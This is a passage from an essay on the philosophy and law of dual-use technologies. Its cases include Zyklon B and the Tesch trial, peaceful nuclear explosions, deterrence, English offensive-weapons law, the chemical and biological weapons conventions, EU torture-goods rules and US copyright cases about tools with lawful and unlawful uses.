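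The mechlorethamine molecule is the same in a shell as in a hospital, but a shell and a vial of medicine are different artefacts. The people who prepared the vial, with its measured dose for injection, wanted to treat cancer. Van de Poel and Kroes can therefore say that the drug embodies the value of health without conceding that anything has changed its value, because doctors and chemists made a new artefact. This makes their account consistent with the example, but it also makes "origin" ambiguous. The drug began as a weapon if its history starts with the molecule, but it is just as reasonable to start with the medicine.

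Civilian research has also led to weapons. In the 1930s a chemist at IG Farben discovered a group of insecticides called organophosphates, according to David Edgerton's chapter *Killing* in *The Shock of the Old*. Some were extremely poisonous to humans and led to the nerve gases tabun and sarin. In the 1950s the British company ICI brought out another organophosphate insecticide, which proved too toxic to use. Weapons chemists made it the basis of a new class of nerve agents that includes VX.

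### Zyklon B

Zyklon B is the most notorious pesticide used to kill people. German chemists developed it in the early 1920s to make hydrogen cyanide, a poison, safer to transport. They soaked the liquid into absorbent pellets and sealed them in tins. When a fumigator opened a tin, the poison evaporated and killed the insects or rats in a ship, warehouse or room full of clothes. Many people can't detect the faint smell of cyanide, so the makers normally added a strong irritant as a warning.

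Bruno Tesch of Hamburg was one of the main dealers in Zyklon B. In a sworn statement published online by The National Archives, he said that he co-founded Tesch & Stabenow in 1924, that the firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe, and that he became its only owner in 1942.

The concentration camps used the gas for its original purpose, to disinfect clothes and control the diseases that lice carry. At Auschwitz, as Edgerton relates, the staff found that it could also kill people effectively. They did not have to alter the pesticide for the first killings. They turned two houses into gas chambers. The SS had already planned large morgues for prisoners who died of hunger and disease, and the planners changed these designs to make gas chambers too.

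Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, did later supply the SS with some that lacked the warning irritant, and its 1944 invoices for deliveries to Auschwitz and Oranienburg recorded the omission. The irritant is useful to any customer who wants people nearby to notice a leak and survive it. The change was small, but Miller's principle requires us to ask what else would justify it, and there are few good answers.

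Tins of Zyklon B made without the warning irritant don't prove intent on their own, because a factory that had run out of the irritant would have produced the same tins. A historian also needs the orders and the testimony. The changed plans for the morgues at Auschwitz-Birkenau are stronger evidence, because a shortage of materials wouldn't lead an architect to turn a morgue into a gas chamber. In both cases, the evidence of murderous purpose comes from the alteration, since the original designs were for a pesticide and a morgue.

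In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's technician Joachim Drosihn. The official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, says the trial concerned the complicity of industrialists in the murder of interned Allied civilians with poison gas. The prosecution had to show that the men supplied the gas knowing what the SS would do with it. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's record of a meeting at which officers proposed killing Jews with cyanide and Tesch advised them on the method. Tesch denied having known of any killing.

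The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and they were executed on 16 May 1946 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Nazi War Crimes Trials*). It acquitted Drosihn. He had visited several concentration camps on business and taught courses for the SS (Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, 2017), but the prosecution couldn't show that he had any influence over the sales. He went back to the firm as a partner.

Everyone agreed that Zyklon B was a genuine pesticide, but this did not save Tesch, because the case depended on what he knew about its use during the war. The same fact seems to have helped IG Farben. Leventhal (1995), in *Information and Technology in the Holocaust*, explains the company's acquittal over the gas by saying that its managers had been told it was for delousing. That was believable because the product was made for delousing. An innocent design history can therefore help hide a murderous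 use, and it does so more convincingly when it is genuine.

### Two identical tins

Suppose a factory fills two tins with the same contents, Zyklon B without the irritant, and gives them the same label. The first is for a customer who fumigates grain stores and has agreed to take extra care because the factory has run out of the irritant. The second fills an SS order for gas to kill prisoners.

If van de Poel and Kroes's conditions are necessary, only the second tin embodies evil, since only it was made for murder. On Klenk's account, the tins must embody the same values, because they give the same people the same abilities in the same conditions. He thinks the rival account is flawed because it allows two physically indistinguishable objects to embody different values. Winner's position is less clear. According to Miller, Winner allows that a value may belong to particular specimens and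 not to a technology as a whole, but he ties that value to the specimens' physical features, and the two tins have the same features.

If a clerk swapped the tins by mistake, the SS would murder prisoners with the tin meant for the grain store, and the other tin would kill weevils. The swap would put no one in more or less danger, and anyone who had to store, ban or destroy the tins would have reason to treat them alike. The order forms are evidence about the people who placed and accepted the orders.

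An object's origins can still reasonably affect how people feel about it. Van de Poel and Kroes mention a mother's wedding ring, which has a value that a perfect copy would lack. Similarly, a museum might want the SS tin but not the other. But Van de Poel and Kroes set the ring aside when they argue against neutrality, because its special value doesn't come from its designed features. The difference between the tins doesn't come from their features either. They could answer that the missing irritant is a designed feature of the SS tin but an accident in the other. That is true, and it is a good reason to judge the two sets of makers differently, but it is harder to see what it adds to a judgement of the tins.

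Outside thought experiments, we usually ask about a device's origin to learn something else. Design history is good evidence of what the makers wanted and knew, so it matters a great deal for blame. It can also explain a feature that would otherwise look arbitrary, such as the extra muffles in the camp furnaces. And it helps us predict what a device will do, because engineers who have spent years optimising something for one task have probably made it good at that task. Someone who found the SS order form before the tin left the factory would have had an urgent reason to stop the delivery.

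Predictions based on a device's design history become less reliable once people alter it, sell it to different customers or find another use for it. Knowing that early computers had military origins doesn't help much in predicting what someone will do with a laptop today. Judging by origin alone would have given the wrong answer for both Zyklon B and nitrogen mustard. The SS killed the first people they gassed at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, an ordinary pesticide, while nitrogen mustard, a cancer drug, came from research on chemical weapons.

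## How to judge a technology by its range of uses

If a device's origins are an unreliable guide to what people will do with it, we can judge it by its uses instead. Critics of a weapon often say that it has few uses besides harm, and defenders of a chemical or a computer reply that theirs has many. Having few other uses could mean that people can't do much else with the device, or only that they don't. It could also mean that the other uses are worth little, or that a safer device would work just as well for them.

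### Possible and practical uses

People could use almost any object in a great many ways, so counting its possible uses tells us very little. In *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, the philosopher of science John Forge (2010) proposes classifying something as dual-use based on whether people are actually able and willing to use it for bad ends, rather than on the mere possibility that somebody might. He applies this standard to research and whole technologies as well as to artefacts.

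Under this definition, an object can become dual-use without changing. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* attributes to Forge a distinction between purpose-built and improvised weapons. A bomber is purpose-built, while a passenger airliner can be an improvised weapon, but only if there are people who can crash it into a building and want to. The definition is hard to apply because willingness is hard to see. By the summer of 2001, the September 11 hijackers had both the training and the intention, so airliners already met Forge's standard, but the airlines and their passengers didn't know it. Anyone who applies the definition has to estimate threats, and Forge's provisional wording allows for that.

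Forge is concerned with harmful uses, but his standard is just as useful for beneficial ones. Someone defending a weapon has an incentive to list peaceful uses that no customer can afford or wants to try. Those uses should count for as little as an attack that nobody is able or willing to carry out.

### Counting uses and weighing them

*Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* could trace the term "dual-use" back only as far as a 1993 text about weapons of mass destruction. According to that text, the feasibility and consequences of controlling such items "depend on the extent of their other applications". "Extent" could mean the number of other applications or their importance, and these two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

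Two imaginary devices show how. The numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 uses | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that do good | 999 | 0 |
| Good done | 999 units | 0 units |
| Uses that do harm | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm done | 10,000 units | 5,000 units |
| Average result of one use | about −9 units | −5 units |

Hypothetical device A does 1 unit of good in 999 of every 1,000 uses and 10,000 units of harm in the remaining one. Device B does 5 units of harm every time. Someone who only counts good and bad uses will condemn B alone, because nearly everything people do with A is good. But A is worse on average, with a net harm of about 9 units per use compared with B's 5. A single-purpose technology is therefore not necessarily the most harmful one.

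A device like device A is easy to overlook. In *Technology is a Tool and a Weapon*, Klapdor (2026) places every technology on a continuum between tool and weapon and says that context determines where it sits. He makes an exception for a technology that "consistently operates as a weapon", which he would treat as hostile in every context. That exception covers device B but not device A, which is a harmless tool 999 times in 1,000.

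The philosophers Seumas Miller (not the Boaz Miller of the Values-Principle) and Michael Selgelid estimate the danger of a dual-use research programme by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. This measure would identify A as dangerous. *Dual-use decision making* describes the approach as explicitly consequentialist, meaning that it judges by outcomes. A does twice as much harm as B, so it is worse even if we ignore its benefits, as some people will who object to such sums because they think no amount of convenience can make up for a murder.

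The result depends heavily on the rare case. If A's catastrophe happened once in 10,000 uses, the good and the harm would almost exactly cancel out. How often people use each device also matters, because a million uses of B would do far more damage than a hundred uses of A.

Knowing that a device is single-purpose still helps us decide what to do about it. If a government bans B, nobody loses anything good, but if it bans A, people lose 999 units of good for every thousand uses. It would be much better to prevent the one harmful use of A, perhaps by checking who buys it, if anyone can find a reliable way to do that.

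Banning A may also mean a smaller loss than it seems. Suppose a third device could do the same 999 good jobs slightly less well, for 0.9 units each, and never cause a catastrophe. People would then lose only about 100 units per thousand uses by giving up A. So we should measure the value of a good use by how much worse off people would be without the device.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Nuclear explosives are a standard example of devices with few uses besides weapons, but their designers spent decades looking for others. In June 1958 the American Atomic Energy Commission announced a programme called Plowshare. Its planners hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to shatter underground rock to release natural gas. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 nuclear tests between December 1961 and May 1973. These uses depend on the same sudden release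 of energy that makes a warhead destructive, so we can't dismiss them as incidental, as we could the use of a shell as a doorstop.

In the Sedan test of July 1962, a nuclear device about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb displaced more than 10 million tonnes of earth in Nevada and left a crater 390 metres wide, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. It also produced more fallout than any other Plowshare test, and some of this came down in Iowa and South Dakota.

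None of the big construction projects went ahead. In 1962 the commission gave up a plan to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast, after the local Inupiat and conservationists opposed it. A sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal got no further than cratering experiments in Nevada. The Lawrence Livermore Lab's *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that the programme never demonstrated the technical or economic feasibility of large-scale excavation, even though Livermore had been the main promoter of the idea. In 1963 an advocate of nuclear excavation had written in *Physics Today* that the economics of large projects were unlikely to be controversial.

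Gas production looked more promising. Three nuclear tests in New Mexico and Colorado released gas, but it contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The Department of Energy says the government and its industrial partners had invested about $82 million by 1974, and that 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that investment. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, which breaks the rock with pressurised fluid instead of a nuclear explosive.

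The Soviet programme was much larger. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) reports 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for 13 different applications. The first made a reservoir at Chagan in Kazakhstan. In the 1990s, radiation at the lip of the crater was still about a hundred times the background level. Planners also wanted to use several hundred devices to dig part of a canal that would carry northern river water towards the Caspian Sea. They eventually dropped the canal, after the sides of a test crater slumped in 1971 and showed that much of the ground on the route was unsuitable. Other explosions hollowed out caverns in salt to store gas condensate, but almost half of those at two sites failed.

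The best case for a peaceful use of nuclear explosives is putting out burning gas wells. In 1966, Soviet engineers set off a 30-kiloton charge about 1,500 metres underground at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, where a well had been on fire for almost three years. The fire went out immediately. They tried the method on five wells and succeeded with four. Nordyke says every other technique available in the Soviet Union had failed on those four, though he thinks conventional American techniques might have worked. When an oil well was leaking into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, American officials dismissed the nuclear option. Nautilus' *How nuclear explosions were used to save the environment* explains that a blast might have destroyed the well without sealing it. So even a proven use may be impractical for people with better alternatives.

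Nordyke, a former director at Livermore who is fairly sympathetic to the Soviet programme, thinks the benefits of its seismic surveys and oil-well work probably exceeded the costs, although Russia has published only a small part of the data. But he accepts an objection that James Schlesinger raised in 1971, soon after joining the Atomic Energy Commission. Peaceful nuclear explosions could matter to an economy only if people used them widely, and each new site would be another possible source of radioactivity for its neighbours. Russia already has more than a hundred such sites, which will need permanent monitoring.

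### Deflecting asteroids

Most of these peaceful uses had a safer substitute available or on the way. Asteroid defence might be an exception. Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote both the hydrogen bomb and Plowshare, later suggested using hydrogen bombs to knock asteroids off course, according to Power Magazine. The World Nuclear Association lists this use as studied but never tested.

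A spacecraft can deflect a small asteroid by crashing into it, without a nuclear explosive. NASA did this in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. But a nuclear explosive can deliver far more energy for its weight, so it may be the only option if astronomers discover a very large asteroid heading for Earth, or discover a smaller one too late for a spacecraft impact to work.

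Deflecting asteroids adds almost nothing to a count of uses, because nobody has ever done it and nobody may need to for thousands of years. But if we weigh uses by their effects, it could matter more than every gas well and reservoir together, since one success might save millions of lives. It is like Device A with the good and the harm reversed.

The asteroid-defence argument justifies only a few nuclear explosives, or perhaps only the ability to build them in time. The nuclear-armed states have about twelve thousand warheads between them, which they built to use against one another. A good use can justify only as many devices as it requires, so the remaining warheads need some other justification.

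### Deterrence

Governments usually justify their warheads by citing deterrence, which, unlike asteroid defence, they practise every day. Miller's principle does not settle whether deterrence is a separate justification for a warhead's features.

Forge distinguishes a technology's primary, derivative and secondary purposes. Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, illustrate the distinction with an assault rifle. The rifle's primary purpose, the one its designer intended, is to kill or injure. Stopping an incident just by threatening to shoot is a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the rifle can kill or injure. Putting a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barracks is a secondary purpose, unrelated to shooting.

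Deterrence is a derivative purpose of a warhead because it depends on people believing that the warhead can kill them. A warhead that everyone knew was disabled would deter no one, but a working warhead that failed to deter an enemy could still destroy the enemy's city. A convincing dummy would deter an enemy just as well as a real warhead, though a state would struggle to keep such a secret for decades.

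A government that wants nuclear deterrence wants the capacity for mass killing in order to deter others, which may be a good reason. But deterrence doesn't give a warhead's features a function separate from mass killing, the way slicing onions gives one to a knife's edge, so it doesn't separately justify those features.

When we weigh uses, however, we should consider deterrence separately, because preventing a war has very different results from fighting one. Like Device A, deterrence passes most days without incident but carries a small chance of catastrophe. The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 gives its supporters weaker evidence than it seems to. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since then.

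Weapons can also outlast the threat they helped to deter. Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* gives the example of American cruise missiles, which helped to deter the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War. When that threat disappeared, the United States rearmed them and used them in the Gulf Wars.

### Is any weapon purely defensive?

Forge argues that no weapons are good only for defence, so someone who accepts that deterrence depends on killing cannot turn to purely defensive weapons instead. In his view, only missions are defensive, and the same weapon can serve in different missions. An aggressor expects the victim to hit back and needs protection, so any weapon that protects people can also help someone planning an attack.

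His main example is missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system that would shoot down Soviet missiles, and he seems to have thought of it as a shield against a first strike. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and then use the shield to stop the remaining Soviet missiles. Anti-aircraft missiles are a more ordinary example. In October 1973 Egypt used them against Israeli aircraft to protect its troops as they attacked across the Suez Canal.

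Forge makes a similar point about precision-guided bombs, which people sometimes defend on the grounds that they spare civilians. An attacker who wants to hit a bridge without hitting a nearby hospital will prefer a precise bomb, but so will one who wants to hit the hospital.

The best reply is that all this may be true but matter little. Hardly anything is purely defensive. A field hospital that sends soldiers back to the front can help an aggressor, and so can a good pair of boots. We need to know how much a weapon helps an attacker compared with a defender, and weapons differ greatly in this. A gun set in concrete to guard a harbour is less useful to an invader than a bomber, because it can't follow an army abroad.

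Forge could answer that even fixed defences have helped aggressors. In 1939 Germany's western fortifications helped it hold the French border with relatively few troops while most of its army invaded Poland. But a country with only fortifications, and no tanks, aircraft or infantry, could not have carried out the invasion. This difference of degree is enough for comparing the likely uses of two weapons. It won't satisfy Forge, who opposes designing weapons in general and wants an assurance that nobody will misuse them.

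Designers can also try to narrow a technology's range of uses. Jai Galliott, a military ethicist who has worked for armed forces, suggests weapons that would abort a strike if they detected a Red Cross symbol, and guns that would not fire for an unauthorised user. Such restrictions would give a weapon fewer harmful uses without making it purely defensive. They help less if they are easy to remove, and an army that controls the software can probably remove them.

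### The level of description

The range of uses also depends on what we are describing. Nuclear physics has a very wide range, from medical scans to dating rocks. A reactor has a narrower range, which includes generating electricity and making isotopes for hospitals. It also produces plutonium, and the United States built its first large reactors to make plutonium for bombs. A warhead has few uses except destroying things and threatening to destroy them.

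It is easy to get the answer one wants by choosing how to describe a technology. Someone defending a warhead can call it "nuclear technology" and mention cancer treatment, and someone attacking nuclear physics can call it the science behind Hiroshima. Both descriptions are true, but using them this way means judging one thing by the uses of another.

Peaceful nuclear explosions show how easily a defence of one artefact can rely on the uses of another. According to the Livermore summary, most of the proposed applications needed specially designed explosives. American designers made a device for gas wells that was less than 20 centimetres wide and produced very little tritium, and one for digging that released far less radioactivity. Excavation is therefore a use of nuclear explosives in general, but not much of a use for a missile warhead. Anyone who defends the missile by pointing to the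 Soviet gas wells is defending a different device.

Still, the peaceful and military devices were never completely separate. Their designs were so similar that the Atomic Energy Commission ran Plowshare as a secret programme from the start, though it later made much of the information public. The advocate in Physics Today acknowledged that the programme would use the same technology and people as weapons work. Nordyke adds that if countries stopped all weapons tests, any peaceful explosion could give a weapon designer useful information.

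Governments understood this, and it made them suspicious of one another. In 1958 the chief Soviet delegate to a conference in Geneva denounced Plowshare as a cover for weapons testing. The Soviet Union began its own programme seven years later. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, would prohibit every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose.

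A reasonable rule is to describe a technology at the level that the decision concerns. A university deciding whether to teach nuclear physics should consider the uses of the subject, and an official deciding whether to approve a pump for export should consider the uses of that pump. Forge's distinction between research, technologies and artefacts is helpful for this reason. The rule won't settle every case, because one decision can affect several levels at once. When Congress funded Plowshare, for example, it paid for digging experiments and also for bomb designers to gain experience.

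Nuclear export controls mostly apply to individual items. As *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) explains, they separate equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or processing fissionable material from dual-use items, which also have other purposes. Dual-use items generally face lighter controls, but officials can still refuse an export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to a weapons programme.

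## How law sorts objects by design and use

Legislators and judges have to decide who may own, carry and sell artefacts, but they can do so without settling whether artefacts can embody values. They combine the factors philosophers argue about: what an object was made for, how someone altered it, what else people do with it, and what its holder intends.

### Offensive weapons in England

In England and Wales it is a crime to carry an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. Section 1 of the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953* defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that the carrier intends for such use. The textbook chapter *Offensive weapons* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) gives examples of each kind.

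| Kind of article | Examples | What the prosecution must prove, besides carrying in public |
|---|---|---|
| Made to injure | Revolver, dagger, knuckleduster | Nothing more |
| Adapted to injure | Potato with razor blades in it, chair leg studded with nails | Nothing more |
| Ordinary | Cricket bat, pick-axe handle, drum of pepper | That the carrier intended to injure someone with it |

An object's design affects who has to prove what. Someone who carries a dagger is guilty unless he can prove an excuse, but to convict someone who carries a cricket bat, the prosecution must prove what he meant to do with it.

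A jury decides whether an article was made to injure by asking whether articles of that kind generally are. It doesn't have to find out what a particular manufacturer intended, so the courts avoid the problem Klenk raises, that designers' intentions are hard to discover. Adding a harmless function to a weapon doesn't help the person carrying it. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife that was also a lighter was just as much a weapon as an ordinary flick knife.

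Even a genuine harmless use may not excuse carrying a weapon. A plumber found with a butterfly knife, whose handle splits in two to reveal the blade, said he preferred it for cutting aluminium. The High Court held in 2019 that an innocent purpose is not automatically a reasonable excuse, and one judge gave the example of a chef who tenderises meat with knuckledusters. A court can ask whether the carrier needed that particular object and whether he was about to use it for work.

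A leading case on offensive weapons involved a hammer, the stock example of a neutral tool. In the 1970s a carpenter got into a quarrel at Blackfriars Underground station, took a hammer out of his case and hit a man on the head. Magistrates convicted him of assault and of having an offensive weapon. He won his appeal on the weapon charge because he had been carrying the hammer for work and decided to hit someone with it only after the fight had started.

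The Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *R v Kalinga* in September 2026 (Hickinbottom, 2026). A passer-by handed Anthony Kalinga a crutch during a fight, and within a second or two he struck its owner with it. The court quashed his conviction for having an offensive weapon but left his assault conviction in place. In an earlier case, a man who walked 30 metres to a street fight with a cricket bat, already intending to use it, was guilty of both offences.

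Hitting someone with an object doesn't make it an offensive weapon, and an object can be one without ever hurting anybody. Ormerod and Laird imagine a man who takes a kitchen knife from Berkshire to Cornwall, intending to injure someone if the occasion arises. The knife is an offensive weapon on the way there, but it may not be on the way home if he no longer has any thought of using it. The label depends on the man's intention as well as the knife because Parliament wanted to stop people before they attacked anyone, and the danger is on the outward journey.

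The 1953 offence applies only in public, so it doesn't cover a dagger in a bedroom drawer. Parliament has dealt with some of these cases by listing weapons that are illegal to possess even at home. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons Table of Offences, Defences and Applicability* names about twenty kinds, including swordsticks and knuckledusters. There are exceptions for museums, theatres and a few others.

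A law that lists banned objects has to describe them, and the descriptions can cover the wrong things. The Home Office acknowledged in *Prohibiting ninja swords* (2024) that no precise historical description of a ninja sword exists, and that the most popular design seems to date from the 1950s. It proposed to ban fixed blades between 14 and 24 inches long with a single straight cutting edge and a certain kind of angled tip. This would also ban a 21-inch Japanese knife for cutting up tuna, but not a 27.5-inch one. A shopkeeper can check a blade against such a description with a ruler, without knowing anything about the customer, but the description doesn't directly cover what people do with the blade.

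Parliament's law on carrying acid doesn't depend on what the substance was made for. It is an offence to carry a substance in public that can burn human skin, unless the carrier has a good reason or needs it for work. The law therefore covers drain cleaner, and its intended use matters only when the carrier has to explain why he has it.

Intention also affects the sentence. Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing a blade or an offensive weapon with intent to use unlawful violence, in public or in private. The maximum is seven years in prison, compared with four for carrying an offensive weapon without an excuse. The section did not come into force when the Act was passed, and ministers have to set a date for it. (The same Act also deals with AI models made for generating images of child abuse.)

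### Chlorine and the general purpose criterion

The German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, and manufacturers use it to make PVC. A treaty that ignored chlorine would leave out a weapon that armies have used, but banning it would do far more harm than good.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons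 and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel.

The definition treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless an exception applies, so, unlike a list of banned substances, it covers poisons that have not been invented yet.

A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon if the manager decides to gas the town with it, even though the cylinder itself hasn't changed. Inspectors can't see that decision, which is why the wording on types and quantities is useful. If a waterworks needs a tonne of chlorine a week and has 500 tonnes in store, an inspector has a reason to ask why, though the manager may have an explanation. If the store contained sarin, a nerve agent, the quantity would hardly matter, because sarin has no use in water treatment.

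The test works badly when an attacker needs only a small amount of a common chemical. Inspectors counting a country's chlorine, for example, would not notice two missing cylinders. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but it still had ordinary reasons to hold chlorine. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, later concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

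The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, mainly so that governments and inspectors know which to watch most closely. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and VX. It also includes the nitrogen mustards, one of which became a cancer drug, so a country may keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine or protection. Chlorine is not on any schedule. Chemicals with fewer peaceful uses therefore get more attention, but whether any chemical is a weapon depends on the holder's purpose.

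The general purpose criterion gives a sensible result for the two identical tins of Zyklon B, one filled for a grain store and the other for the SS. It classifies a tin by the current holder's purpose, not the purpose for which the factory filled it. If a clerk swapped them, the tin that reached the SS would be the weapon.

Governments can still disagree about what a permitted purpose includes. The treaty permits police to use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theatre where militants held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died, mostly from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members voted 85 to 10, with many others abstaining or absent, to treat the use of such aerosols as inconsistent with law enforcement.

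### Germs and quantities

The older Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bars its members from holding biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease). This test resembles Miller's third condition, that nothing else reasonably justifies an artefact's features, but it applies to a stock of agents or toxins. A laboratory can justify a few vials of anthrax by saying that it is testing a vaccine, but it could not justify several tonnes that way, whatever its director sincerely intended.

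Quantity is a weaker guide for germs than for chemicals, because germs multiply. A government with a few legitimate vials of bacteria and some large fermenters could grow enough for a weapon in weeks, and the fermenters may also be legitimate equipment in a vaccine factory. Protective research is similarly hard to classify, since a scientist may need to grow a dangerous strain to find out whether a vaccine works against it.

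The treaty makes no such allowance for delivery systems. It bans any weapons or equipment designed to use these agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so even one anthrax bomb would violate it.

The bigger problem is that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, as there is for chemical weapons. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it, even though the definition clearly covered that work.

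### Why possession can be enough

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make its prohibitions part of their own criminal law, and police don't need to wait for evidence of a plan before acting against someone who keeps sarin at home. To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 person in 10,000 intends mass killing and that such people are 100,000 times more likely than others to have a nerve agent.

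In a population of 100 million, 10,000 people have the intention. If one in ten of them holds a nerve agent, that makes 1,000 people. Among the other 99.99 million, the rate is one in a million, which makes about 100. So about 1,000 of the 1,100 holders intend mass killing, or 91 per cent. The same result comes from multiplying the odds:

(1 / 9,999) × 100,000 ≈ 10, or odds of about 10 to 1

Before the police found the flask, the probability that its owner intended mass killing was 0.01 per cent.

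Suppose they find a laptop instead. If would-be mass killers own laptops at the same rate as everyone else, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. If would-be killers were 10 per cent more likely to own one, it would rise only to about 1.1 in 10,000, so a ban on laptops would punish roughly 9,000 harmless people for every dangerous one.

Possessing an object is stronger evidence of bad intent when the object has few innocent uses. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep a nerve agent, so most of the few people who keep one have a bad reason. For objects with more innocent uses, it may make sense to check buyers instead. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a would-be killer, and would-be killers are 100 times likelier than others to buy some chemical in bulk. About 1 per cent of bulk buyers would then be dangerous, which is too few to justify treating every buyer as a criminal but may be enough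 to justify asking for identification.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the 91 per cent depends entirely on the ratio of 100,000. Even if it is right, about one holder in eleven has no plan to kill anyone. A court could not convict somebody of plotting murder on that evidence alone, but it can convict him of breaking a clear rule against possession, which he could easily have obeyed. A researcher with a good reason can apply for a licence, and an unlicensed holder then looks more suspicious, because most innocent holders have licences. A ban also protects people from a collector who means no harm but stores his flask badly.

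The same reasoning supports the English rule on knuckledusters less strongly. Many people might carry one to look tough or because they are frightened, so carrying one is much weaker evidence of a plan to injure someone, but the law still requires the carrier to prove an excuse.

### Goods for execution and torture

The European Union's regulation on torture goods, now Regulation 2019/125, comes closest to a legal category of single-purpose technology, though most of the goods it covers harm one person at a time. It bans trade with non-EU countries in goods that have "no practical use other than" execution, torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The list includes guillotines, electric chairs, thumbscrews and airtight vaults for killing people with gas. A museum outside the EU may still be able to import a guillotine from the EU for display.

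The word "practical" lets officials ignore uses that are merely possible, but they still have to make a moral judgement. The banned list also includes belts that give a prisoner electric shocks. A manufacturer would say that these have a practical use in keeping dangerous prisoners under control. Execution is itself a practical use in countries that have the death penalty. The EU doesn't count these uses in a product's favour, and a survey of how customers use shock belts couldn't show whether it is right to exclude them.

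Goods that have other uses need an export licence instead. Thiopental is an anaesthetic that American prisons also used in lethal injections, and they bought some of it from a British dealer. In 2011 the EU began to require authorisation to export such drugs when they could go to executioners, while hospitals could still buy them.

A torturer can also use a plastic bag or electrical cable, and customs officers can do little to prevent this. The regulation itself also doesn't stop a company inside the EU from manufacturing banned goods, because it covers trade across the EU's borders and related services.

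### Video recorders, file-sharing and internet access

American copyright law has the most developed set of court decisions about tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. A film studio loses money when people copy its films, but nobody dies, so judges can reasonably accept a good deal of copying to protect a useful technology. The cases are still helpful because judges had to decide when the supplier of a tool is liable for what its customers do with it.

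In 1911 the Supreme Court heard a case against a company that had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors. The company argued that people could watch the film innocently, for example in private. The Court held the company liable anyway, because it had made the film for public showing and advertised it for that use.

The Betamax, a video recorder that people used to record television programmes at home, was harder to classify. Universal and Disney sued its maker, Sony, and in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Sony. They borrowed a rule from patent law. Someone who knowingly sells a part "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent is liable, but someone who sells an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses is not. They held that the recorder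 needed only to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" for Sony to avoid liability for selling it.

Sony's video recorder was capable of substantial lawful use. Many viewers recorded programmes to watch them later, and some copyright owners were happy for them to do so, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, who testified in the case. The majority also pointed out that holding Sony liable would give two studios control over the sale of a machine that people used mostly to record other companies' programmes.

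The word "capable" makes the test lenient, because it counts possible uses as well as actual ones. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority worded its standard three different ways in three consecutive sentences. One version required that the product be widely used for legitimate purposes, which is a stricter test.

The difference mattered in 2005, when the court considered Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that gave away file-sharing software. According to the judgment, published online by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The software companies disputed the figure and said that people also used the software lawfully, for example to share Shakespeare. Three justices doubted that this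 was enough lawful use, but three others thought it was. One of those three observed that only around 9 per cent of Betamax recording had been of the authorised kind.

The court avoided the question by looking at the companies' aims. StreamCast had planned to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service in legal trouble, and one of its proposed advertisements read, "What will you do to get around it?" All nine justices agreed that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows this by its words or actions. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, but the court added that this alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

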